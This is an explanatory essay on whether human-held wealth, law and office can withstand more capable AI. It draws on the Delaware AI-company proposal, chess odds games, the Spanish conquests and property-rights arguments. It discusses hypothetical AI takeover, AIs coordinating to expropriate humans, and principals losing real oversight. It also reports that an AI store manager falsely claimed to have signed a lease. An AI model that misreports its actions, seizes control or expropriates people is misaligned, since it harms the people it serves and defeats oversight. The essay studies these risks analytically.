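# How long stored institutional power can hold out against more capable AI

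## What is stored power, and what would it mean to hold out with it?

People and their institutions own almost all the world's wealth and hold almost every legally recognised office, but AI systems are overtaking people at one kind of thinking after another. Wealth, law and office come from the past, and they continue to give power to whoever holds them even after someone else becomes more capable. How long they would do so against a more capable AI is an open question in the study of AI risk. Business history, political history and economics are relevant because firms, ruling classes and monarchs have been in comparable positions.

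A proposal in Delaware shows what the situation could look like for a single owner. Nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered in the state, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, according to Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. A draft bill, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would add a new kind of business called the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. An AI agent would run its daily affairs. An agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. At the agent's direction, the company could hold and sell property, take on obligations and go to court in its own name. The company would have one member, a person or a corporation, who would have to keep it funded. In return, the law would shield that member from the company's debts.

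*Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* (The Next Web, 2026) describes cautious terms. A committee that includes the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the chief justice would choose the participants, which could not engage in banking. Officials could suspend a company or ask a court to dissolve it, and the scheme would lapse after 30 months. The proposal comes from interested parties. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026) was written by Nay, who heads Norm Ai, the firm building the framework, and Patibanda-Sanchez, the Secretary of State, who would help run it. As of mid-November 2026, nobody had introduced the bill.

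Suppose, though, that some such company thrives for a decade. It trades mostly with other AI-run companies, under contracts that AI drafted. It keeps a full log of its actions, as the law requires, but the log is far too long for anyone to read. The member may still sell the company, close it or install a different agent. But she no longer knows why the company acts as it does, and she has noticed that owners who interfere earn less than those who don't. She has complete legal control of the company, but it is much less clear whether she controls it in any other sense.

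Nobody is in that position yet. The nearest thing is Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco where an AI agent named Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). The human owners gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. In its first two weeks it mishandled staff schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna also claimed to have signed the lease, although the law required a human notary. The owners can see these mistakes and could dismiss Luna at any time, while the Delaware member in the example has the same right of dismissal but much less idea of when to use it.

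### Stored power, superior cognition and two kinds of authority

The member has stored power, which is capital, legal authority, office and recognised legitimacy that somebody built up earlier and that work for their holder whatever the holder's present ability. Capital is the most familiar form. A share, for example, pays the same dividend however clever its owner is. A firm's capital also includes complementary assets, the other things it needs to profit from a technology, such as distribution, licences, a brand or customer relationships. Legal authority is the right to give binding orders, backed by courts and police, for instance by voting shares, granting a permit or passing a statute. Institutional position is the holder's place in an organisation, such as a ministerial post or a board seat, together with the legitimacy that makes subordinates comply without asking for a reason each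 time.

These forms of power weaken in different ways. An investor who keeps every share can still become poorer relative to a rival whose wealth grows faster. A minister can stay in office but find that decisions have already been made by the time they reach the ministry.

On the other side stands superior cognition, a lasting advantage in planning, analysis, persuasion and speed of decision. A person, a group or an AI system can have it. The advantage has to be lasting, since a run of good luck or one brilliant hire does not put an established holder at a permanent disadvantage. The present holder of a position is the incumbent, and the newcomer who could displace that holder is the entrant. Often the two are also principal and agent: the principal is the party for whom work or decisions are done, and the agent is the party that does them. (An "AI agent" is usually an agent in this older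 sense too, but the older sense covers human lawyers, managers and viziers as well.)

Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, which political economists call de jure power. Real authority is effective control over decisions, whoever holds that right, and is close to what they call de facto power. A company's owner has formal authority over it, but a manager whose recommendations the owner never rejects may have most of the real authority.

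*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that people who hand decisions to AI can still keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. A better test of real authority than who makes the daily choices is therefore whether the principal could notice a bad decision, reverse it, and put someone else in charge without unbearable losses. The Andon owners pass this test easily. The Delaware member has the formal power to put someone else in charge but probably couldn't notice a bad decision.

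An AI can also hold a title without the control it implies. Albania has had an AI "minister", Diella, since September 2025, with the job of fighting corruption in public procurement. A year later, prosecutors were looking into the agency that built it over suspected bid-rigging, as ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports. Prime Minister Edi Rama said in Paris in November 2026 that he was aiming for procurement run entirely by AI, according to 24 ore's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje*. But the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj* reports that his economy minister aims to start using AI in the process next autumn, so Diella has held its title for over a year without yet doing the job.

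### The gradual disempowerment thesis

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how people could lose control without anybody seizing it. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces them step by step. This could happen even if each system follows its instructions throughout. Most other scenarios of AI catastrophe depend on a sudden event, such as a coordinated betrayal by AI systems. The paper came out in January 2025, and a version appeared that July at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

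Kulveit and colleagues ask why economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well, and distinguish two mechanisms. The explicit one is that people vote, strike, boycott and legislate. The implicit one, which they think probably matters more, is that large institutions have always needed human labour and thought, so they have had to keep people alive, reasonably well educated and more or less willing to cooperate. This second mechanism is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

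Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into more complex work. AI may be able to do that work too, which would remove the need for human workers. Firms that insist on close human oversight would then lose ground to firms that do not. An AI system can be copied for the price of computing power, while a human expert takes years to train, and human labour is subject to taxes and safety rules that mostly don't apply to AI. Even before the machines are good enough to do a job, people and their employers stop investing in the skills for it once they expect it to disappear. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that before anyone competes with fully autonomous AI, people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants, and that those teams may win even where their output no longer reflects the values of the humans in them.

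In the economy, people would lose their income first. Wages have made up about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI does the work, most people lose the money that now lets them influence what producers make. This loss may not look alarming at first. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages rise as automation advances, then collapse before the last task is automated.

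States depend on people for taxes, for soldiers and police who might refuse an order, and for the officials who interpret the law. The usual example of a state that depends less on its citizens is the rentier state, which lives on revenue from oil or similar sources. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) goes further and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That hardly fits Saudi Arabia, a rich country whose citizens have gained a good deal from oil while having little say in government. The Saudi case supports the narrower claim that a state can ignore its people's opinions if it does not need their work, but it does not show that such a state will let them go hungry.

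Culture is the least obvious of the three. Ideas and customs have always needed people to carry them, so one that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now produce and pass on cultural material themselves. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives the example of "Sydney", a volatile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was slight, but the case is an example of a pattern that spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

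Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence across these systems can run in any direction, so we can't assume that the state will rein in the market or that public opinion will rein in the state. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using money to win favourable policy and favourable attitudes. Remedies may also move the problem to another system. If governments tax AI profits and support everyone out of the proceeds, people keep their incomes but depend on a state that no longer needs them. If all three systems drift together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and by then perhaps unable to recover.

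This is a series of conditional arguments with historical analogies. Critics dispute several of the steps. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), for example, disputes the assumption that AI progress will be uninterrupted.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

How bad the outcome is depends on which of two versions occurs. In relative disempowerment, humans stay prosperous while their share of influence shrinks. They might live on dividends or a universal basic income in a booming economy that increasingly serves ends no person chose. Kulveit and colleagues compare the cultural side of this to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whose traditions are livelier than they have been in a long time but still marginal in the surrounding states. Elections could continue, with politicians relying on AI to tell them which laws to pass, draft those laws, and explain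 existing ones.

In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, even if entertainment is nearly free. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or markets might stop maintaining supply chains that only humans use. Relative disempowerment can become absolute, but not necessarily soon, and a long prosperous period before then would be hard to tell from success.

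### Why the thesis does not give a date

Kulveit and colleagues argue that those who resist the pressure to automate will "eventually" lose out to those who do not, but nothing in the mechanism they describe fixes how long that takes. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* notes that they give neither a probability nor a timetable. The only dates in their paper come from a quotation of Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who puts most of the danger between 2030 and 2040. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that "gradual" means gradual compared with an overnight takeover, so the process could still take only a few years.

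The gap matters because people start with both mechanisms. When human labour is no longer needed, the implicit mechanism disappears, but the explicit one remains at first: votes, shares, statutes and the right to dismiss. This is stored power. The thesis implies that it will weaken too, since strikes and boycotts lose force when nobody needs the strikers and few people have wages to withhold. But a shareholder's dividend does not depend on her labour, and Kulveit and colleagues allow that capital ownership could carry people through the relative phase. They cite one writer, Millidge, and one historical case against relying on it. The case is the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs.

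Incumbents also write many of the rules under which entrants compete. They could require human oversight of important decisions, tax AI revenue or forbid AI systems to own assets. Kulveit and colleagues expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to evade it. They may well be right, but it would still matter greatly to the people living under such a rule whether it lasted three years or sixty.

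### Three losses, three dates

"Losing control" covers at least three events, and they can happen decades apart.

Human principals lose real authority when they can no longer effectively make decisions or overrule them. This is the hardest of the three to put a date on, because it can happen without any public event. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make and the amount of money those systems spend unsupervised. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi warn, in an August 2026 paper summarised by EconoTimes, that people who must repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions may pay less attention, and that long automation may erode the skill they need to judge those actions. The number of human approvals a company records is therefore a poor guide to real authority, since it could rise every year while the approvals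 mean less.

Economic share is the part of wealth and income that belongs to human owners. It can fall while those owners grow richer. If human owners begin with all of an economy worth 100, and the economy grows tenfold to 1,000 while their holdings triple to 300, their share drops from 100% to 30%. Leakage is the part of newly created wealth that goes to entrants instead of existing owners, and its size largely determines how fast the share falls. Ownership gives some protection against this. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on corporations that AI would run for human owners, observes that an owner will not readily let the company's assets serve some private goal of the AI. This protection works only as long as the owner can tell when that is happening.

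A human holder loses formal title when the law, or whoever enforces it, stops recognising them. This loss is usually documented and dated. It is also the weakest evidence of the three about who is running things, as the Delaware member shows. Still, a title is never quite worthless, because the holder could often use it to take back real authority. Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only once realistic ways of restoring human influence are gone. The losses don't have to come in the order given here. An expropriated landlord loses title first and everything else with it, while a figurehead may keep title and fortune for generations after others have taken over the decisions. Much disagreement about AI and human control comes from treating one of these dates as if it were all three. thezvi reads the economist Tyler Cowen as assuming that owning an AI means controlling it,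 in which case only the date of lost title would matter.

### The position in late 2026

The strongest AI systems now outdo most specialists at many purely intellectual tasks, and companies are handing them longer stretches of work. Luna's blunders date from April 2026 and involved a mid-sized model, so they understate what AI can manage today. Formal title has barely passed to AI. No AI system yet has its own legal identity, human owners stand behind the companies that AI helps to run, and Albania's AI minister is a lone and mostly symbolic exception. The workplace evidence doesn't show people leaving the chain of command either. EconoTimes reports that a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of more than 20 companies found workers doing less of the process by hand and more supervising of the systems that do it. This raises their formal position, but how much real authority they gain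 depends on whether they can still tell when the system is wrong.

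## Does greater intelligence by itself bring power?

Many arguments about AI risk treat intelligence as a form of power, which implies that AI systems would gain control more or less automatically once they were capable enough. For example, the introductory website AISafety.info argues that humans have power over chimpanzees because humans are smarter, and would defeat them even if the two species were equal in number. If greater intelligence wins that reliably, stored institutional power cannot hold out for long against more capable AI.

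### Patel's argument

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recounts a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel adds that the definition would also make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. The definition in effect equates intelligence with power, so the claim that the more intelligent side prevails becomes trivially true and can't be used to predict which side will prevail.

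If we instead define intelligence more narrowly, as skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people are plainly not the most intelligent. Physicists do not run the world, and Patel suspects that extreme power correlates even less with abstract ability than with height, though he gives no data. He thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead us because their designers made them to reward little besides strategic reasoning. Outside games, power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate. Trump's power, for example, is largely stored power, because it comes from the great authority given to him by a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate.

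Patel argues that developers currently make AI smarter by training it on valuable tasks such as coding, and that ability at those tasks is not strongly correlated with power. He accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has, and he does not conclude that people will stay in charge. He thinks intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. The economist Garett Jones has argued that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, while a nation's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well the nation does, though the national figures are disputed. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain had many people like him and built a global empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, without any single AI outthinking the rest of the world.

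On this route, people's share of the economy would shrink first. The automated firms would win customers and capital under existing law, so human owners and officials could keep their titles for some time. It is unclear whether the firms would continue to respect those titles, and Patel has separately proposed giving AIs a stake in the existing order so that they would.

His evidence about individuals is weaker than it looks. A reader on the Dwarkesh Podcast site asks whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. If not, intelligence may be a strong input to power, even though charisma and appetite for risk matter too. Presidents and physicists are also all human, and a weak correlation between intelligence and power among humans is little evidence about the effect of a much wider gap in intelligence. AISafety.info also avoids the narrow definition of intelligence by including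 any trait that contributes to effective decisions. Superior cognition, as defined earlier, likewise includes persuasion and speed but excludes office and legitimacy. The remaining question is to what extent a more capable party can acquire office and legitimacy, and how quickly.

### Copies and groups

The strongest reply to Patel is that AI systems may be better than people at cooperating. The reader who asked about a president with an IQ of 70 points out that humans on the savannah are powerful only in large enough groups. A single AI is already a group in this sense, because it can copy itself, transfer memories and share weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum adds that human groups have to combine people with different talents, which gives power to whoever is best at directing others. Thousands of near-identical copies might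 pursue a common goal without needing anyone to direct them.

Patel had argued much of this case himself. Dwarkesh Podcast's *What fully automated firms will look like* argues that people overlook the collective advantages of AIs, which can be copied, merged and scaled in ways that humans can't. He was only 25% sure that the essay roughly described how such firms would work. His two essays are compatible, since both attribute the advantage to the firm. Together they imply that the right comparison is between a population of AI systems and the human institutions they compete with, rather than between one AI and one politician.

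The main question is how well the AIs would coordinate. Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs with merely human-like skills would be a civilisation-level problem if they were about as numerous as people and sought to disempower humanity. *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* objects that this assumes fluid coordination across the whole AI population. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that assumption. It had seven small language models repeatedly choose whether to use a limited resource or hold back. Whether more sophisticated groups did better or worse depended on how much capacity there was per agent. In an earlier run of the same game with much larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, the more capable models did worse. But the agents were competing with one another, and current models are much more capable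 than any of them. The results show that ability doesn't guarantee coordination, and they leave open how well copies with a shared goal would coordinate.

Coordinating with its own copies also doesn't earn an AI the trust of the people who hold offices and assets. A firm can manage without much of that trust if it sells something people want, but a government can't.

### Chess with missing pieces

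Patel is right that games isolate strategic skill. This makes them a poor model of politics but a good way to measure how large a head start offsets a given gap in ability. Chess players have long used "odds", in which the stronger player starts without some pieces. The weaker player's extra material resembles stored power because the player has it from the start, regardless of ability.

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal removed pieces from the side of Stockfish 14, one of the strongest chess programs, and played it at the highest level on the website Lichess. He estimated his own Elo rating at about 1,100 and Stockfish's at 3,549. Every 400 points of difference in Elo multiplies the stronger player's odds of winning by ten, so he had roughly one chance in 1.3 million of winning an even game.

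Playing against Stockfish with an extra queen, he won nine games out of ten. With two extra bishops he won about half, though he describes only four games. With an extra rook he needed about 20 games to get a draw and 30 more to get a win, and with an extra knight he lost every time. He tried to avoid blunders and trade pieces whenever he could. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth 9 points and a rook 5, he began the queen games with 39 points against 30, a lead of 30%. Trading off all the bishops and knights made it 27 against 18, a lead of 50% in a simpler position with fewer traps. The extra rook was much less useful because it starts in the corner, and by the time he could bring it into play, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference.

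titotal concludes that some resource imbalance is always too large for intelligence to overcome. But his numbers are hard to square with the experience of Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster whom he quotes. Kaufman, rated about 2,400, breaks even at knight odds with pupils rated around 1,800, so the knight is worth some 600 points at that level. It is worth about 1,000 when the weaker player is an international master (the title below grandmaster) and perhaps 50 between eight-year-olds, who lose pieces by accident all the time. Yet two bishops seemed to be worth about 2,450 points to titotal, a fairly weak player.

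Commenters on the LessWrong copy of the post *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* give the likely reason Stockfish struggles when it is a queen down. Stockfish looks for the move that is best against perfect replies. When it is a queen down, every move loses to perfect replies, so it doesn't favor positions in which a human is likely to go wrong. A strong human giving odds would complicate the game and set traps.

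Volunteers working with Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network chess program, have since built versions that do this. They trained the queen-odds version against a model of strong human players. *Search-contempt* (2025) explains why ordinary search was a handicap. Examining more positions improves an engine's play at odds only up to a point, after which it starts to play like standard engines, which are worse at odds. A new search method that avoids this added about 150 Elo points against humans online. In March 2025 Kaufman, who runs the bots on his home computers, estimated that a player needed a Lichess blitz rating of about 2,550 to break even with an extra queen. titotal's rating was 1,200, so although he won nine games in ten with an extra queen, he would probably have lost to an engine designed for queen odds.

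Grandmasters have played these engines many times. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) announced the first knight-odds match at slow, "classical" time limits. Kaufman gave the score in a forum thread, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), which also has the result for Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) covers Hikaru Nakamura's match. The rook results are from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). The last row is from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), where Leela started without its queen and the human started without a knight.

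| Leela's handicap | Human opponent | Time per player | Score, human first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Joel Benjamin, grandmaster | 60 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 4.5–3.5 |
| Knight | Fabiano Caruana | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 0.5–8.5 |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 2–14 |
| Rook | Club event, average rating 2,166 | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 9–22 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 14.5–44.5 |
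| Queen for knight | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | 20–14 |

Xiong won a $300 prize that several other grandmasters had tried for without success. Nobody else managed an even score at that time limit.

Extra material can clearly make up for less skill, but how much depends on how good the weaker player is and how much time the players have. In *Queen for Knight challenge*, Whittington (2026), a chess programmer, objected that very fast games prove little because people make silly mistakes in them. Kaufman accepted that the bot's rating would be several hundred points lower in long games. For rook odds, the Jerusalem report puts the difference in human play between fast and slow games at about 600 points. Even in the Benjamin match, Leela moved within a second or two, so nearly all the extra thinking time went to the human. If the comparison carries over, an institution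 that can insist on slow procedures keeps more of the value of its resources than one that has to respond at the speed of an AI competitor.

The games also show how a large advantage disappears. In Jerusalem nobody won with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with over 90%. Players typically lost the value of their extra rook through small errors, until one serious mistake made the game close. Leela also kept improving while the handicap stayed the same. After Benjamin's win in January 2025, Kaufman called beating grandmasters in slow knight-odds games a realistic near-term goal. By December the Jerusalem report estimated that a player would need a rating of about 2,600, that of a strong grandmaster, to break even at those odds. Few slow games support that estimate, but a fixed advantage may have stopped being enough within the year.

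### What chess leaves out

Chess has fixed rules, and both players see the whole board. Neither can recruit allies, hide, or act twice while the other is thinking. titotal accepts that outside chess, secret information, new technology and defections would favour the more intelligent party. The LessWrong commenters go further and doubt that a weaker but smarter party would start an open fight when it could make alliances and gather resources in secret.

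Some of the differences help the incumbent, though. Human owners and governments can change the rules or switch off the computers, while a chess player who sweeps the pieces off the board forfeits. titotal mentions that an AI caught early would still depend on people for electricity and servers. He also suggests that people might defeat a very intelligent rogue AI with the help of a less intelligent one they could control.

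It is also unclear how much skill matters in more complex environments. In noughts and crosses, anyone past a low level of ability can draw against any opponent. Chess has many more possible moves, so skill matters more, and several commenters infer that even a small advantage would be decisive in the real world. Another replies that real-world outcomes also depend heavily on chance. A much better meteorologist would hardly beat an amateur at predicting the weather on one particular day next year, and a struggle for control might be similarly hard to predict. Both views are intuitions that chess results cannot confirm or refute.

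The most serious difference for Patel's argument is that a chess player never has to persuade a piece to move. The experiments measure what resources are worth to someone who firmly controls them, whereas Patel's account of power is about how people get and keep that control.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Conquest is a better test in this respect because soldiers and subjects can change sides. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues that a small force with a modest advantage in technology and cunning can sometimes quickly conquer a large part of the world. He infers that an AI would not need godlike abilities, or more power than everyone else combined, to do the same.

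Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatan in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, including more than 200,000 in its capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés took the emperor hostage in his own palace and was driven out of the city with heavy losses in 1520. He returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spanish troops and 80,000 to 200,000 local allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. Francisco Pizarro reached Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He captured the emperor in an ambush, and the Spanish then ruled through captives and puppets while they put down rebellions. By 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque had carried out a plan to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean. He usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and in several battles his opponents had more cannons than he did.

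Kokotajlo doubts that weapons explain all this. He thinks that if Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors and trained them to use it, they would not have conquered Mexico. He attributes the difference to the invaders' strategic and diplomatic skill, which they had gained from earlier conquests.

Critics objected that disease was a major reason the Spanish conquests succeeded. Smallpox swept through Mexico during the war, and a plague was devastating the Inca empire when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo first qualified his conclusion as holding "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", then withdrew the qualification after reading three long histories. His best evidence is Afonso, who succeeded without a plague. But Afonso wanted ports rather than an empire, had more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro, and had better ships in a campaign for control of the sea. Both cases in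 which a tiny force brought down an empire involved epidemics. An epidemic can weaken a state more than the death toll suggests, because it kills the people who pass on orders and settle successions.

The local allies matter even more. At most about one in eighty of the attackers at Tenochtitlan in 1521 was Spanish. Most of the resources that defeated the Aztecs were already in Mexico, held by neighbours and resentful subjects whom Cortés persuaded to use them against the capital. Pizarro arrived during a civil war, just after the emperor had defeated his brother, and some Inca generals later joined the Spanish. Afonso also depended on allies, whom he won by exploiting local conflicts. Kokotajlo counts winning allies as part of the invaders' skill, which is fair, but that skill would have achieved little against a united opponent. These cases therefore don't show 500 men overcoming the resources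 of an empire by themselves.

This supports Patel's view that power depends on cooperation, but it also means that incumbents can't count on their size to protect them. Stored power is much less effective when its holders are divided, and a capable newcomer can exploit the divisions. The newcomer can also use the incumbent's own authority. Pizarro stayed alive and gave orders to the Incas through the emperor he held prisoner, who was still formally in charge but had lost much of his real authority to Pizarro. The Spanish did not fully dominate the region until 1572, four decades after the ambush. In Mexico, the Spanish later broke their treaties with their local allies and took control of the whole region, so the allies lost what they had won.

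In all three cases, the invaders had more experience of conquest and some better technology, but nothing suggests that they were more intelligent than the people they fought. Kokotajlo says only that an intelligence advantage might bring an AI the same benefits that experience brought the invaders. He is not a historian, and we can't estimate how often such attempts work from three successes chosen because they were spectacular.

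In his own AI scenario, people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers end up as the real rulers. AI systems already work inside the firms and governments whose power is in question, so servants who seized power from within are a closer parallel than foreign conquerors.

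## Why would abler newcomers go on honouring existing rights and offices?

Unlike Pizarro, AI systems that work inside firms and governments rely on the same contracts, budgets and chains of command as the people they serve, so they could lose a good deal if those stopped working. Some writers think this gives even much abler AIs a selfish reason to leave human property and offices alone. *The case for AI property rights*, by Guive Assadi, makes this argument most directly. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories.

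### Property and office as coordination

Owning a house is useful because other people act as though you own it. The neighbours stay out, the bank lends against it and the police remove intruders, and each of them does so partly because the others do. Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which each party does best by doing what it expects the others to do. In 1740 David Hume had already compared property to two men who row a boat in time with each other without having promised each other anything.

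Office works in much the same way. Officials carry out a minister's order because they expect the treasury to fund it and the courts to uphold it, however able the minister is. Even a conqueror may find the convention useful. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview with Daniel Filan, Assadi points out that the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobility after the conquest because people already recognised them, which made the country easier to run. The family kept a title but lost most of its authority.

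Changing such a convention is hard even for people who dislike it, because they have to agree on a replacement and whoever moves first is treated as a thief or a rebel. But if enough people come to expect a change, the old arrangement can collapse quickly, since it survived only because people expected it to. A right that has lasted for centuries may therefore fail with little warning.

### Assadi's argument

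Assadi asks why the rest of the United States does not seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would win any war. He thinks they hold back mainly because every other owner would wonder who was next. People would work and invest less, leaving the looters with less to buy. AIs that owned property would have the same reason to spare humans, even if human labour had become worthless and people lived entirely on rents and dividends.

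A rough calculation shows how strong that fear has to be. Suppose humans own 10% of all wealth, and AIs seize it and divide it in proportion to what they already have. An AI with 9 units then has 10, so it has reason to hold back only if it expects to lose more than a tenth of its new total to later seizures or a damaged economy. If humans own half of all wealth, seizing it doubles the AI's holdings, and the expected loss would have to exceed half. The break-even loss, as a fraction of the AI's new total, equals the human share of wealth. On these assumptions, human property is most tempting early on, when people also have the most means to defend it, and becomes less worth stealing as AIs earn more of their own.

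Assadi's main historical evidence is "War Communism", the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921. The government nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and banned private trade. Assadi told Filan that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall the policy caused. And the Bolsheviks attacked nearly everybody's property at once, which self-interested AIs would have no reason to do, so people have more to fear from AIs that take from one group and spare everyone else.

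Assadi considers three arrangements that could replace the present one. In one, a single superintelligent AI owns everything. It would have nobody to reassure, and he accepts that property rights would not protect people from it. He thinks this would require a runaway process in which AI improves its own software faster and faster. In a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, that happens if software efficiency more than doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Assadi thinks the historical data make this about as likely as not. But those data come from years when chips and training data were also growing, and he puts the chance of a runaway with a fixed stock of chips at 5–10%. Without a runaway, he expects AIs to work alongside people for a long time, partly because the best models could not yet reliably book a flight when he wrote. Models have improved a great deal in the year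 since, so AIs may work alongside people for less time than he assumed.

In another scenario, AIs that are superhumanly good at coordinating divide the world among themselves. Assadi replies that perfectly rational parties can still fail to agree, because they hide information or cannot bind their future selves. AIs might jointly build a "treaty bot" to enforce their bargains, but one of them could plant a back door in it. He adds that Amazon doesn't rob a man selling ice cream on a beach, though it is vastly more sophisticated than he is. But both live under a state that would punish the theft, so the example doesn't explain why such a state would go on protecting the seller after abler parties had come to run it.

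The remaining alternative is a regime that protects every AI's property and no human's.

### Could AIs exclude only humans?

A reader gives the main reason to worry in *Retiring Humans*, a blog post by the economist Robin Hanson. Robots would have an obvious characteristic to coordinate around, and present societies have no comparable dividing line. "AIs keep their property and humans don't" is an easy rule to state, and no AI would lose property under it. If AIs were confident that the rule wouldn't change, they could seize human property with little fear for their own.

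Filan suggested to Assadi that AIs might cut out whoever no longer did useful work. Assadi doubts that the seizures would stop there. He answered that AIs that are useful today will later become obsolete, so a model that had saved some wealth would not want a precedent for taking it from the unproductive. Even if the most capable AIs had no such fear, they might depend on less capable ones, who could respond to the seizure by refusing to work for the same wages.

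Filan replied that the strongest AIs could take the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves on them, which a human conqueror can't do with land. Assadi said that the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy the computers first, and that an economy might always need small, cheap models for repetitive work. If developers could keep upgrading the same AI, it would not become obsolete. Assadi answered that people might then be upgradable too, though Filan expected that to be harder.

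The argument therefore depends heavily on whether AIs expect to become dependent themselves. It also works only if nearly all of them refrain from expropriation. Filan imagines that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of attempting some expropriation, and that after one attempt the others would have less reason to refrain. If 200 AIs each had that chance independently, the probability of at least one attempt would be 63%. Assadi calls this concerning but thinks the other AIs might police the offender to protect the system. He puts the risk of an outcome such as human extinction or enslavement at around 5–10% if AIs have property rights, and at perhaps double that if they don't.

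AIs don't have those rights today. The Delaware company described earlier would hold property in its own name, but the AI running it would own nothing. Until that changes, AIs have no property to lose, so Assadi's reason for restraint doesn't apply to them.

### Retirees and taxpayers

Hanson had made a similar argument in 2009. *Prefer Law To Values* compared living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly want neighbours who are law-abiding enough to respect their property. He thought people could prosper for a long time if robots kept the peace with humans under the same law that robots used among themselves. When he later put the comparison to about 70 retired people, many still thought only empathy stops younger people from killing retirees and taking their belongings. Hanson thought they were overlooking the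 economic reasons.

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, a book about an economy run by emulated human brains, repeats the comparison between humans and retirees. One review on the economics site Econlib (2016) takes him to mean that robots would dominate people no more than ordinary workers dominate shareholders. Another Econlib review calls his retiree argument much weaker than it looks. The argument has a serious gap. Workers expect to grow old, so a 30-year-old who votes to rob pensioners sets a precedent that could later be used against her. No AI will become an elderly human, so the parallel works only if AIs expect some equivalent of old age.

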